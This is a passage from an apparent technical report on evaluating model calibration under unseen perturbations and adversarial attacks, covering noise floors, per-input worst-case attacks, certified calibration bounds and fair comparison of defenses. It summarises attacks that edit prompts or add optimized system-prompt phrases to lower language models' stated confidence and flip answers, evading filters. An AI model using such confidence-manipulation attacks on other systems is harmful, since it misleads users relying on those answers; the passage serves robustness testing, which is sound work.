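|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1-0.8B | 0.037 | 0.213 | +0.176 |
| Tev1-4B | 0.029 | 0.030 | +0.001 |
| Nimble-9B | 0.024 | 0.087 | +0.063 |
| Clef-Flash-9B | 0.069 | 0.075 | +0.006 |
| Clef-27B | 0.049 | 0.032 | −0.017 |

Only Tev1-0.8B and Nimble-9B were noticeably worse on HANS. Tev1-4B and Clef-27B scored about as low on HANS as a perfectly calibrated model would with so few questions.

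### How many questions each cell needs

A tester can choose the sample size by deciding on the smallest calibration error $\delta$ that would matter, and then using enough questions to keep the noise floor at or below half of it:

$$n \ge \frac{2.5\,M\,a(1-a)}{\delta^2}.$$

If the tester will report the worst of about 20 cells, the number should be roughly twice as high, because the largest of 20 calibrated cells is expected to be about 1.45 times the noise floor, and 1.45² is 2.1. With ten bins and an accuracy of 0.7, this gives:

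| Smallest error that matters | Questions, single cell | Questions per cell, worst of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 530 | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 4,500 |
| 0.02 | 13,400 | 28,000 |

The single-cell figures agree well with a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, although the simulation measured squared gaps. Roelofs and colleagues needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a miscalibration of 0.02, and with fewer than 500 they could reliably detect only errors above 0.10.

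Once the results are in, the tester can estimate the noise floor by simulation instead of using the formula. The simulation keeps the model's actual confidences and thousands of times randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, calculating ECE each time. Reporting the average simulated ECE next to the measured ECE lets readers see how much of the score could be chance.

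A team with too few questions can use fewer cells, for example by testing one severity per family, or rely more on the signed gap, which has no noise floor. Adding perturbed copies of the same questions helps very little, because a question that is unusually hard for the model is likely to be hard in every copy.

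## Testing against attacks that choose a perturbation for each input

Worst-family ECE measures calibration when every question comes from the family that a defense handles worst. An attacker can do more harm by trying several versions of each question and using whichever one the model handles worst. The model can then be badly calibrated on the chosen versions even if it is perfectly calibrated on every family.

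### Two calibrated families and an attacker

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, always with confidence 0.5. Under family X it gets the first 50 wrong and the other 50 right. Under family Y it does the opposite:

| Version of each question | Right, questions 1–50 | Right, questions 51–100 | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always Y | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
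| X or Y at random | about 25 | about 25 | about 0.50 | about 0 |
| Attacker's choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The attacker uses X on the first half and Y on the second. The worst-family ECE is 0, but the ECE under attack is 0.50.

A random mix of perturbation families can't have a higher ECE than the worst family, but this limit doesn't apply to an attacker that chooses a perturbation for each question. In a random mix, the questions that receive each family are a random sample of all the questions. The attacker uses a family only on questions where it makes the model fail, so the answers to those questions aren't typical of that family.

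The per-input worst case is the highest calibration error that an attacker can produce by choosing an allowed perturbation for each question separately. A tester can estimate it from the cells already scored, since they contain the same questions in several versions. If the model answers version $v$ of question $i$ with confidence $c_{iv}$, and $y_{iv}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

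$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_v\,(c_{iv}-y_{iv}) \;\le\; \text{worst-case ECE} \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max_v\,|c_{iv}-y_{iv}|.$$

The left side is the largest signed gap the attacker can create, and ECE is never smaller than the signed gap. The right side is the average distance between confidence and outcome when the attacker maximizes that distance for every question. ECE can't exceed this average because opposite errors within a bin cancel. In the example, both sides are 0.50.

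A model that is perfectly calibrated on each version of a question can still score badly on this measure. Suppose a model has confidence 0.9 on ten versions of every question, and each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right. It gets all ten right for only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the questions. The attacker can find a wrong answer to each of the others, so the signed gap is $0.9 - 0.35 = 0.55$. In practice, answers to different versions of a question are usually correlated, which would make the gap smaller. But the gap can only grow as the tester adds versions, so a fair comparison of two defenses requires the same number of versions for each.

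A defense has to make the model answer more versions correctly or lower its confidence on the versions it gets wrong. Lowering confidence everywhere wouldn't solve the problem, because a confidence of 0.35 would match accuracy under attack but would be 0.55 too low on ordinary questions.

### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that language models state in words. They mainly tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller runs on Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. They used 200 questions from each of three datasets and asked for confidence in four ways, some with written reasoning and some without.

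One class of attacks edits the words or characters of a prompt and keeps edits that lower the model's stated confidence. Replacing words in the question with synonyms lowered average confidence by 5.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and randomly substituting, swapping and deleting words in the question lowered it by 7.6 points. These averages include many questions on which the attack failed. Where it succeeded, confidence fell by about 18 points. The largest average drop in any setting was about 30 points.

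The answers changed much more than the confidence. The attack with random word edits changed 42% of the originally correct answers and 74% of the incorrect ones. Obadinma and Zhu also report that attacks changed up to 100% of the correct answers, but the published percentages for one such setting are consistent with a model that had only 7 of 200 answers right before the attack. The edits were checked only with an automatic similarity score, so some of the changed answers may be correct answers to altered questions.

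The other class of attacks adds a phrase to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The same phrase serves for many questions, so this is not a per-input attack. As a control, the researchers added random words related to confidence:

| Added text | Llama 3 8B: drop in confidence | Llama 3 8B: right answers changed | GPT-3.5: drop in confidence | GPT-3.5: right answers changed |
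|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 | 45.2% | 0.8 | 5.9% |
| Optimized words | 10.3 | 55.9% | 1.6 | 6.9% |
| Optimized natural-sounding text | 3.4 | 7.2% | 6.7 | 6.5% |

Optimization clearly caused the drop in confidence. But random words changed almost as many answers as optimized words did, so optimization contributed little to those changes.

Obadinma and Zhu found notable underconfidence after the attacks. But an attack that lowers an overconfident model's confidence can improve calibration by bringing confidence closer to accuracy. ECE rose in 16 of 24 comparisons for GPT-4o but in only 10 of 24 for Llama 3 70B. In one case it rose from 0.097 to 0.229, and in another it fell from 0.300 to 0.187. Each comparison used 200 questions, so many of the smaller changes could be sampling error.

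In a further experiment, the researchers deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important ones. As they deleted more words, the answers changed more often, but average confidence stayed within about 15 points of its original level even when most of the question was gone. This result is more worrying for calibration because an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer may not have to manipulate confidence at all.

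Existing defenses against harmful prompts helped little. One defense, which rephrases each prompt before the model sees it, raised Llama 3 8B's average confidence by 24.8 points on one dataset when the prompts contained no attack. Filters for suspicious text missed most of the added phrases.

### Holding out types of attack

A defense can also overfit to the attacks used in its training, so the tester should hold out some types of attack.

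Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran a large early test of this kind on image classifiers. They used adversarial training, which attacks the network's training images throughout training and teaches it to classify the results correctly. Their 32 attacks covered five types at six or seven sizes each:

| Type | What the attacker may change |
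|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | Every pixel value, each by at most a fixed amount |
| $L_2$ | Any pixels, within a limit on the square root of the summed squared changes |
| $L_1$ | Any pixels, within a limit on the sum of the absolute changes |
| JPEG | The values that JPEG compression uses to represent the image |
| Elastic | The positions of pixels, as if stretching the image |

Training against elastic attacks transferred poorly to the other types. At the larger sizes, it generally improved accuracy against large elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against every other type. Training against $L_2$ attacks transferred better. It gave slightly lower accuracy than $L_\infty$ training against $L_\infty$ attacks, but higher accuracy against the other four types.

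Kang and colleagues needed a range of perturbation sizes to see this, because the harm from elastic training appeared only at the larger ones. They recommend starting at a size so small that training against it barely affects ordinary accuracy, and ending at one that defeats even networks trained against it or confuses people. When they deliberately chose ranges of unequal strength, $L_1$ and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were. These experiments measured accuracy, not calibration.

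Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, designed a defense specifically for unseen attacks. They reasoned that a network can't sensibly extend high confidence to images far from its training data, but it can extend low confidence. Their method trains on half clean and half attacked images. For an attacked image with change $\delta$, the network learns to reproduce the probabilities

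$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

Here $\mathrm{onehot}(y)$ puts all the probability on the correct category, $K$ is the number of categories, $\epsilon$ is the largest change used in training, and $\rho$ is 10. With ten categories, the target probability for the correct category is 1 for an unchanged image, 0.41 for a change of size $\epsilon/10$, and 0.10 for a change of size $\epsilon$, the same as for every other category.

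The classifier then rejects images on which its confidence is low. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. They trained only on $L_\infty$ attacks. The table gives the percentage of errors among accepted images, for photos of house numbers (SVHN) and for CIFAR-10. The version of adversarial training in the table also used half clean images and could also reject:

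| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, new method | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, training size (seen) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| $L_\infty$, double size | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| $L_2$ | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| $L_1$ | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| A few pixels ($L_0$) | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Image border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

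On CIFAR-10, the new method is worse than adversarial training on the seen attack but much better on most of the unseen ones. Someone who tested only on the seen attack would have chosen the wrong defense. However, the new method gives almost no protection on CIFAR-10 when the attacker doubles the size of the perturbation.

Although the method's name includes "calibrated", these figures don't measure calibration directly. The SVHN threshold does give a lower bound on overconfidence. All accepted images had a confidence of about 0.6 or higher, but under the double-size attack the network classified only 46.9% of them correctly, so it was overconfident on them by at least about 0.13 on average. It could be underconfident on rejected images, since a confidence near 0.10 is far too low if the network still classifies many of them correctly.

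### Adapting the attack to the defense

The tester has to withhold the attack type from the builders, but the attacker should know everything about the finished defense. If the attacker doesn't, the test may measure only how well the defense resists attacks designed for other models.

The defense developed by Stutz and colleagues, for example, rejects inputs that the network classifies with low confidence. A standard attack lowers the network's confidence in the correct category. This may cause an error, but the error may have low confidence and be rejected. The defense would then look strong because the attack wasn't designed to produce high-confidence errors. Stutz and colleagues therefore also ran attacks that maximize confidence in any wrong category. They also changed the search procedure and allowed it up to 1,000 steps, whereas 200 were enough against ordinary adversarial training.

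They used the same approach on two published detectors of attacked images. On SVHN, with attacks of the size used in training, the error rates were 91.0% and 73.0%, compared with 39.1% for their own method.

Testing calibration under attack requires an attack that targets calibration. Obadinma and Zhu compared stated confidence on ordinary movie-review sentences with stated confidence on versions that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers. It fell by at most 5%. The altered sentences also reduce accuracy, so a model whose confidence barely changes could be much more overconfident on them.

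An attack can also damage calibration without changing a single answer. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, tested four such attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Each attack made tiny changes to the pixels and kept the predicted category the same:

| Attack | ECE, standard training | ECE, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
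| None | 0.037 | 0.090 |
| Lower confidence in the correct category | 0.472 | 0.116 |
| Raise confidence in the correct category | 0.011 | 0.074 |
| Lower confidence in the predicted category | 0.252 | 0.135 |
| Raise confidence in the predicted category | 0.237 | 0.009 |

The strongest attack raised ECE from 0.037 to 0.472 without noticeably changing accuracy. Adversarial training made the network much harder to attack in this way, but its ECE without an attack was higher.

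The direction of the attack also matters. An attack that raised confidence in the predicted category almost eliminated the adversarially trained network's calibration error, which suggests that the network was underconfident. A tester who tried only this attack would have concluded that attacks improve calibration. Testers should therefore search both for wrong answers with high confidence and for right answers with low confidence.

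Attacks on text models should also be adapted to the defense. If a defense lowers confidence whenever it detects a misspelling, the attack should use edits that produce correctly spelled words. A test limited to obvious typos would overstate the defense's robustness because the attack is weak.

### Why a found attack gives only a lower bound

If a search finds perturbations that produce an ECE of 0.30, the true worst case is at least 0.30. It may be far higher, because no search can try every perturbation. For the same reason, a search that finds no damaging perturbations doesn't prove that the defense is safe.

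Stutz and colleagues measured how much a limited search can miss. They ran seven attacks on SVHN with a total of 84 starting points, then chose the most harmful result for each image:

| Defense | Error, best single run | Error, worst result for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| Their method | 23.6% | 39.1% |

The situation with families X and Y also occurs in real data. Different runs fooled the network on different images, so combining them made a much stronger attack than any single run. The combined attack also cut the new method's advantage from 28.5 points to 16.9. A weak search favors defenses for which harmful perturbations are hard to find, even when they exist.

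The tester should therefore report the worst-case error at several search budgets, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 tries per question. If the error is still rising at the largest budget, the true worst case is probably well above the reported figure. If it has leveled off, another kind of search might still find a higher error.

For a language model that samples its answers at random, the tester should also rerun the selected versions and score the new answers. The search will have picked some of these versions only because they happened to produce a wrong answer the first time. Scoring the first run would therefore exaggerate the harm, and the result would no longer be a reliable lower bound.

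### Certified calibration

A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation can cause more than a certain error, so it bounds the worst case from above. Emde and colleagues extended certificates to calibration. Their method starts with guarantees that, for each image, no change up to a radius $R$ can alter the predicted category or move the confidence outside a known range from $l_n$ to $u_n$.

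They obtained these guarantees with Gaussian smoothing. They classified 100,000 copies of each image with random noise added, then combined the results. If one category wins by a large margin, a small change to the original image can't overturn the outcome. Because the method relies on random samples, each guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

The worst Brier score follows directly. The attacker can't change which answers are right, so the most harmful choice is the lowest possible confidence on right answers and the highest possible confidence on wrong ones:

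$$\text{worst Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{right}}(1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}}u_n^2\right].$$

This is the exact maximum for the given confidence ranges.

ECE is harder because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Take two answers and two bins, split at 0.5 (invented numbers). The right answer can have a confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, and the wrong one from 0.3 to 0.6:

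| Attacker's choice | Right answer | Wrong answer | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the Brier score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Keep the answers in separate bins | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.445 |

The attacker gets a much higher ECE by making the wrong answer slightly less confident, because it then falls into a different bin.

Emde and colleagues therefore wrote the search for the highest ECE as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous numbers. The yes-or-no choices assign each answer to one bin. The continuous numbers are the confidences, each of which must lie within both its certified range and its assigned bin.

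The solver isn't guaranteed to find the maximum ECE, so the result is only an approximate certificate. It still found values up to about 0.2 higher than a simpler search did by following the gradient of a smoothed version of ECE.

The Brier bound can supply a real guarantee for ECE. ECE is at most the average distance between confidence and outcome, which in turn is at most the square root of the Brier score. The table applies this to the figures for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. The approximate ECE and the Brier bound are the lowest values among the models with nearly the best certified accuracy, so they may come from different models:

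| Radius | Images certified as correct | Approximate worst ECE | Worst Brier score | ECE limit from the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.289 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.363 | 0.60 |

The guaranteed limit is loose at the smallest radius but close to the approximate value at the larger ones. Both are above 0.5 at those larger radii, and an ECE that high makes confidence almost useless. The perturbations are still small. An attacker who spreads a radius of 1.00 evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each color value by about 2% of its range.

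Emde and colleagues also developed a defense that trains on attacks against calibration. At a radius of 1.00, it lowered the approximate worst ECE from 0.564 to 0.471. At 0.20 it made almost no difference (0.278 against 0.272), and on ImageNet the effects were only 1–2%. The defense was trained and evaluated on the same kind of bounded pixel change, so the result doesn't show that it would work against an unseen type of attack.

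The certificates also cover only images whose predicted category provably stays the same. With families X and Y, the attacker can change whether each answer is right, so a certificate of this kind would cover none of the questions, including those that caused the error of 0.50.

These methods don't transfer directly to language models. Words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, and no radius separates harmless paraphrases from harmful ones. For a short, fixed list of edits, the tester can try every combination. If five words in a question each have three acceptable synonyms, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ versions, including the original. After running them all, the tester can use the earlier formula to calculate guaranteed limits on the worst-case ECE for that list and those questions. With 20 such words, each question would have about a trillion versions, and the tester would have to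 go back to searching.

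## Comparing defenses fairly, and what held-out tests have found

To judge whether a defense that reaches an ECE of 0.07 on held-out paraphrases was worth training, the tester has to run methods that need less compute through the same cells. If dividing the undefended model's scores by one fitted number gives an ECE of 0.08, for example, the defense has added very little.

### Four controls

| Control | What the tester does | Explanation it can rule out |
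|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | Repeats the training with unperturbed questions, for the same number of steps | Any extra training on this task would have helped |
| Clean temperature | Fits one temperature to the undefended model on clean questions | The model only needed a general correction for overconfidence |
| Seen temperature | Fits one temperature on perturbed questions from the families the defense used | One number fitted to perturbed data does as well as the training |
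| Held-out temperature | Fits one temperature on labeled questions from the held-out cell | None (it shows how far one temperature could lower the ECE) |

The held-out temperature serves only as a reference, because fitting it requires correct answers from the perturbation family that is supposed to be unknown. A defense can still outperform it, since training can change which answers get high confidence.

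Temperature scaling takes almost no compute, so the tester should also apply the seen temperature to the defended model and to the model fine-tuned on clean data. Otherwise the result may depend only on which model got a correction.

The same controls work for stated confidence. The tester converts a confidence $c$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, divides by the temperature and converts the result back to a confidence. This fails if the model often states a confidence of exactly 1, because the log-odds are then infinite and no temperature changes them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes this problem with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among supplied options and rounds its probabilities to two decimals. About three quarters of its answers had a probability of exactly 1.00. For such a model, a better control replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value.

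The methods should also have access to the same information. Some defenses need extra model calls for every question, or a batch of unlabeled test inputs. If a defense makes ten calls per question, a fair comparison includes another method that makes ten.

### How much of the error one temperature could remove

Suppose a model chooses between two options in a very large cell of paraphrased questions (invented numbers). On half of the questions, its confidence is 0.988 and its accuracy 0.750. On the other half, its confidence is 0.941 and its accuracy 0.567. With two options, a temperature $T$ changes confidence from $c$ to $c_T$ by the rule

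$$\frac{c_T}{1-c_T} = \left(\frac{c}{1-c}\right)^{1/T}.$$

The two confidences are odds of 81 to 1 and 16 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of both, which gives 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, or confidences of 0.90 and 0.80. Suppose the clean temperature is 1.33 and the seen temperature is 2:

| Temperature | Confidence, first half | Confidence, second half | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.306 |
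| Clean (1.33) | 0.964 | 0.889 | 0.268 |
| Seen (2) | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.192 |
| Best for this cell (4) | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.050 |

The original ECE of 0.306 has three parts. The seen temperature removes 0.114. A higher temperature would remove another 0.142, but finding it would require labels from the held-out family. No temperature can remove the remaining 0.050, because one high enough to lower confidence on the second half to 0.567 would also lower confidence on the first half to about 0.60, far below its accuracy.

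The 0.142 reflects a failure of transfer, because the model is more overconfident on paraphrases than it was on the seen families. A defense could fix this by better choosing how much to lower confidence. To remove the 0.050, a defense has to tell the two halves apart and treat them differently.

Developers usually choose the temperature that gives the correct answers the highest likelihood, not the one with the lowest ECE. In this example, the usual method would give a temperature of about 5 and leave an ECE of 0.056. The report should state how the temperature was chosen. In a small cell, the ECE that no temperature removes also includes the noise floor.

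### Tuning budgets, seeds and test conditions

If a team tries 20 settings for its defense and one for a control, some of the difference in their results comes from the extra tuning. Both should get the same number of tries, on the same tuning families, with the same rule for choosing the final setting. This also applies to published methods used as controls, since their default settings may suit a different model.

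Results also depend on the seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. Suppose three runs of a defense have held-out ECEs of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, and three runs of a control with the same seeds have 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09. The defense's average ECE is 0.01 lower, but a 95% interval for the difference, defense minus control, runs from −0.035 to +0.015.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* gives rules for what such an interval allows a team to claim. They depend on a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, which the team has to choose before it sees the data:

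| Claim | Condition on the difference, defense minus control |
|---|---|
| Better | The 95% interval lies entirely below zero |
| No worse | The upper end of the 95% interval is below the margin |
| Equivalent | The 90% interval lies between minus the margin and the margin |
| No difference detected | None of these |

With a margin of 0.02, the defense in the example is no worse than the control, but the team can't claim that it is better. The team can't claim equivalence either, because the 90% interval extends down to −0.027, beyond the −0.02 limit. The rules explicitly forbid treating an interval that includes zero as evidence that two methods perform alike, though people often do this.

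The interval should account for the sampling of questions as well as the variation between runs. In one comparison, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested two rules for setting confidence thresholds on 24 combinations of model, language and settings. Counting only random variation in the procedure, one rule accepted detectably more answers in 21 of them. When the calculation also included the sampling of questions, only 4 of those differences remained detectable.

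The team should also choose the main test condition in advance. With five families at three severities, there are 15 conditions in which a useless defense might look good by chance.

### AugMix and AutoLabel

Most of the direct evidence on calibration under unseen perturbations comes from image classifiers of 2019 to 2023, which are much smaller than current models. In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) retrained classifiers with several augmentation methods and measured ECE on corruptions kept out of training. One method was AugMix (2019), which trains on mixtures of altered images. They used one chain of alterations instead of three because it was more accurate. Another method, which they call RandAug, applies one randomly chosen alteration to each image.

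Both methods normally tell the network to put all its probability on the correct category, however distorted the image. Qin and colleagues suspected that this teaches the network to be confident on inputs far from ordinary photos. Their method, AutoLabel, lowers the target instead. It sorts the altered images into groups $S$ by how strong the alteration is, and after each pass through the training data it updates the target probability $\tilde{y}$ for each group:

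$$\tilde{y}_{\text{new}}(S) = \tilde{y}_{\text{old}}(S) - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{ECE}(S)\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{conf}(S)-\mathrm{acc}(S)\big).$$

It measures ECE, confidence and accuracy on validation images with the same alterations. If the target is 1, the step size $\alpha$ is 0.02, and the network is overconfident with an ECE of 0.10, the new target is 0.998. The target goes back up if the network becomes underconfident.

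Qin and colleagues also included a simpler control, label smoothing, which uses the same slightly lowered target for every image. They tried values from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01. The corrupted columns average ECE over all corruption types and five severities:

| Training | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAug | 0.041 | 0.130 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
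| RandAug, label smoothing | 0.024 | 0.082 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| RandAug, AutoLabel | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| AugMix | 0.045 | 0.109 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| AugMix, label smoothing | 0.026 | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| AugMix, AutoLabel | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.014 | 0.042 |

In a separate experiment with the same kind of network, standard training gave an ECE of 0.176 on the corrupted CIFAR-100 images. AugMix reduced it to 0.109, and AutoLabel lowered this to 0.042. So training on some alterations can greatly improve calibration on others, at least on average.

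Label smoothing alone gives about two thirds of AutoLabel's improvement on the corrupted CIFAR-100 images, whether the augmentation is AugMix or RandAug. Without that control, we would credit AutoLabel's learned targets with a gain that comes mostly from lowering every target a little. The table doesn't include temperature scaling, which might account for more of the gain. On ImageNet, AutoLabel improves AugMix's ECE on corrupted images by only 0.007, and each figure is an average of two runs.

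Training and test are also less strictly separated than they appear. Qin and colleagues say that none of their ten alterations overlaps with the test corruptions, but one alteration changes color, an operation that AugMix removed because of such overlap. The test corruptions come from the standard benchmark, and AugMix's error rate was about three points higher on more dissimilar corruptions.

Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for networks that train against small adversarial pixel changes, which are clearly different from fog or blur. ECE on the corrupted images was:

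| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.158 | 0.176 |
| Adversarial | 0.105 | 0.135 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial (Stutz and colleagues) | 0.099 | 0.161 |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 0.079 | 0.067 |
| Adversarial, AutoLabel | 0.065 | 0.062 |

On CIFAR-100, label smoothing gives over 90% of AutoLabel's gain over ordinary adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues' method, which did well against unseen attacks when it could reject images, barely improves on standard training on this dataset. It lowers confidence according to a fixed formula that apparently doesn't match how accuracy falls under these corruptions.

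Some papers' held-out tests exclude only the exact corruption used in training. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* trains with Gaussian noise and leaves it out of the scores, but still includes shot, speckle and impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, the nine training methods in the comparison rank almost the same by accuracy on shot noise as on Gaussian noise, with a rank correlation of 0.93. ECE on shot noise is therefore weak evidence about calibration on unseen families.

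### A temperature fitted on one corruption

Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested the seen temperature itself. They took existing image classifiers and 5,000 calibration images, and made five more copies of these images at increasing levels of pixelation. They then compared three ways of choosing a temperature:

1. Fit it on the clean images.
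2. Fit it on all six copies together.
3. Fit one temperature per copy, then use the one from the copy on which the classifier's mean confidence is closest to its mean confidence on the test images.

The test left out pixelation, along with brightness, contrast and saturation, which the classifiers had already been trained on. Compared with the clean temperature, the pooled temperature lowered ECE under strong corruption but raised it under mild corruption. The increase is probably because a single temperature for all levels is too high for nearly clean images and makes the classifier underconfident on them. Matching by mean confidence avoided this increase and lowered ECE further under strong corruption.

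Salvador and colleagues also repeated the experiment with other corruptions in place of pixelation, always leaving the chosen one out of the test, and found that the choice had no significant effect on overall performance. A temperature is a single number, so it can't encode features specific to pixelation as a trained network can. It can still be wrong for another corruption if confidence and accuracy fall by different amounts there. An average over test corruptions could also hide poor results for a few pairs of chosen and test corruptions.

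The results on new kinds of pictures were more mixed. The table gives ECE on photos collected a decade after ImageNet, on black-and-white sketches, and on office and household objects in a new visual style (an average over 12 changes of style). TransCal is an earlier method that gives more weight to calibration images resembling the unlabeled test images:

| Recalibration | Newer photos | Sketches | New style |
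|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.088 | 0.223 | 0.140 |
| Clean temperature | 0.048 | 0.161 | 0.139 |
| Pooled temperature | 0.047 | 0.159 | 0.125 |
| Matched temperature | 0.044 | 0.107 | 0.143 |
| TransCal | 0.123 | 0.522 | 0.113 |

On newer photos and sketches, fitting on pixelated images adds almost nothing to the clean temperature. The matched temperature helps a lot on sketches but is the worst of the five on new styles, where TransCal is the best. TransCal does very badly on sketches, so testing on only one of these shifts could have made either method look better than the other.

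The matched temperature also uses extra information, a batch of test images that all have the same kind of change. Salvador and colleagues found that 100 unlabeled images were enough, but software that receives one question at a time doesn't have such a batch.

Matching by confidence works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. The language model LLaDA was almost as confident on math problems with swapped characters as on clean ones, so the method would probably treat them as nearly clean and choose a temperature that is much too low.

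### Language models

For language models, *Confidence Is Not a Promise* offers recent evidence on training with noise. It tests models that sort short requests into five purposes, such as playing music or checking the weather. Its author fine-tuned Laya on such requests. With a confidence threshold set on clean text, Laya's accuracy on accepted requests fell below the 95% target in 11 of 12 conditions with typos or mixed noise in Portuguese and English. In each of those 11, it did so for at least 95% of the random calibration samples. Jev missed the target in 9 of the 12 conditions, though less consistently.

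The author then repeated the fine-tuning with noise in half of the training requests. The comparison has a good control, the same training without noise, and averages three seeds. It also has a main condition fixed in advance, which combines typos in 10% of words with swapped neighboring words and missing capitals, punctuation and accents:

| | Gain on clean text (95% interval) | Gain on noisy text (95% interval) |
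|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | +0.3 points (−0.1 to 0.8) | +1.6 points (0.7 to 2.4) |
| English | +0.3 points (−0.2 to 0.8) | +0.8 points (0.1 to 1.5) |

Choosing the test condition in advance matters when gains are this small. Each language had six typo and mixed conditions. If noise training had no effect, the best of six independent English results with this much sampling error would still show an average gain of about 0.5 points.

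However, this isn't a test on held-out noise. The training noise, which the author describes only as "a random operator", apparently comes from the same set as the test noise. The gains may therefore be smaller on other kinds of errors, such as speech recognition errors.

The comparison also measures accuracy, not calibration. In Portuguese, noise training raised accuracy on noisy text from 0.930 to 0.946, recovering about half of the accuracy lost to noise. The fine-tuned model's threshold accepted nearly every request. If it still does after noise training, accuracy on the accepted requests would be close to 0.946, so the threshold could still miss its 95% accuracy target.

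In a stricter test from the same work, the author chose a threshold for Jev on English requests and applied it to the same requests in 51 other languages and regional variants. Jev may have been trained on these languages, but they played no part in choosing the threshold. Its ECE was at most 0.030 in every language, an excellent worst-group result. In Javanese, its accuracy was 9.4 points lower than in English, and the ECEs imply that its mean confidence was at least 4.8 points lower.

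Yet the 95% threshold held in only 8 of the 51. It accepted over 99% of the English requests, on which Jev was right 96.1% of the time. In German, accuracy was 94.2%, so accepting nearly everything missed the 95% target even though Jev's confidence was still well calibrated. A low worst-group ECE therefore doesn't guarantee that a threshold set by accuracy on clean data will hold, and teams that use one should test it on held-out families too.

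Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, use perturbations to estimate how reliable a model's answer to the original question is. Their method first asks a question with a fixed list of possible answers and records the answer and its confidence $p$. It then asks again with distractors that favor the other answers, such as a false statement that Wikipedia gives a different one. With $k$ distractors, it computes

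$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \,:\, \text{answer changed}} p_j, \qquad \delta = \Big|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} p_j\,\Big|, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta},$$

where $p_j$ is the confidence after distractor $j$. (The actual formula adds a tiny constant to $\delta$ to avoid division by zero.) Suppose the first answer has a confidence of 0.95. One distractor changes the answer, with confidence 0.80, and another doesn't, with confidence 0.90. Then $\mu$ is 0.40, $\delta$ is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 6. If neither had changed the answer, $\lambda$ would be 10. The method rescales $\lambda$, turns it into a factor between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve, and multiplies the original confidence by that factor.

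Across seven classification benchmarks and six language models, CaliDist reduced ECE from 0.23 to 0.07 on average. It fits the curve separately for each task, on a small labeled validation set, so the reduction is evidence that a model's reaction to distractors helps calibrate its answers to ordinary questions from a familiar task, but not that confidence stays calibrated when the question itself contains typos or unfamiliar wording.

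The formula gives some reason for doubt about such questions. CaliDist can only lower confidence, because the factor is always below 1. If a model is underconfident on some held-out family, the method will make its average confidence less accurate. A model may also misread a paraphrase and keep its wrong answer despite every distractor, and the method would then leave its confidence too high.

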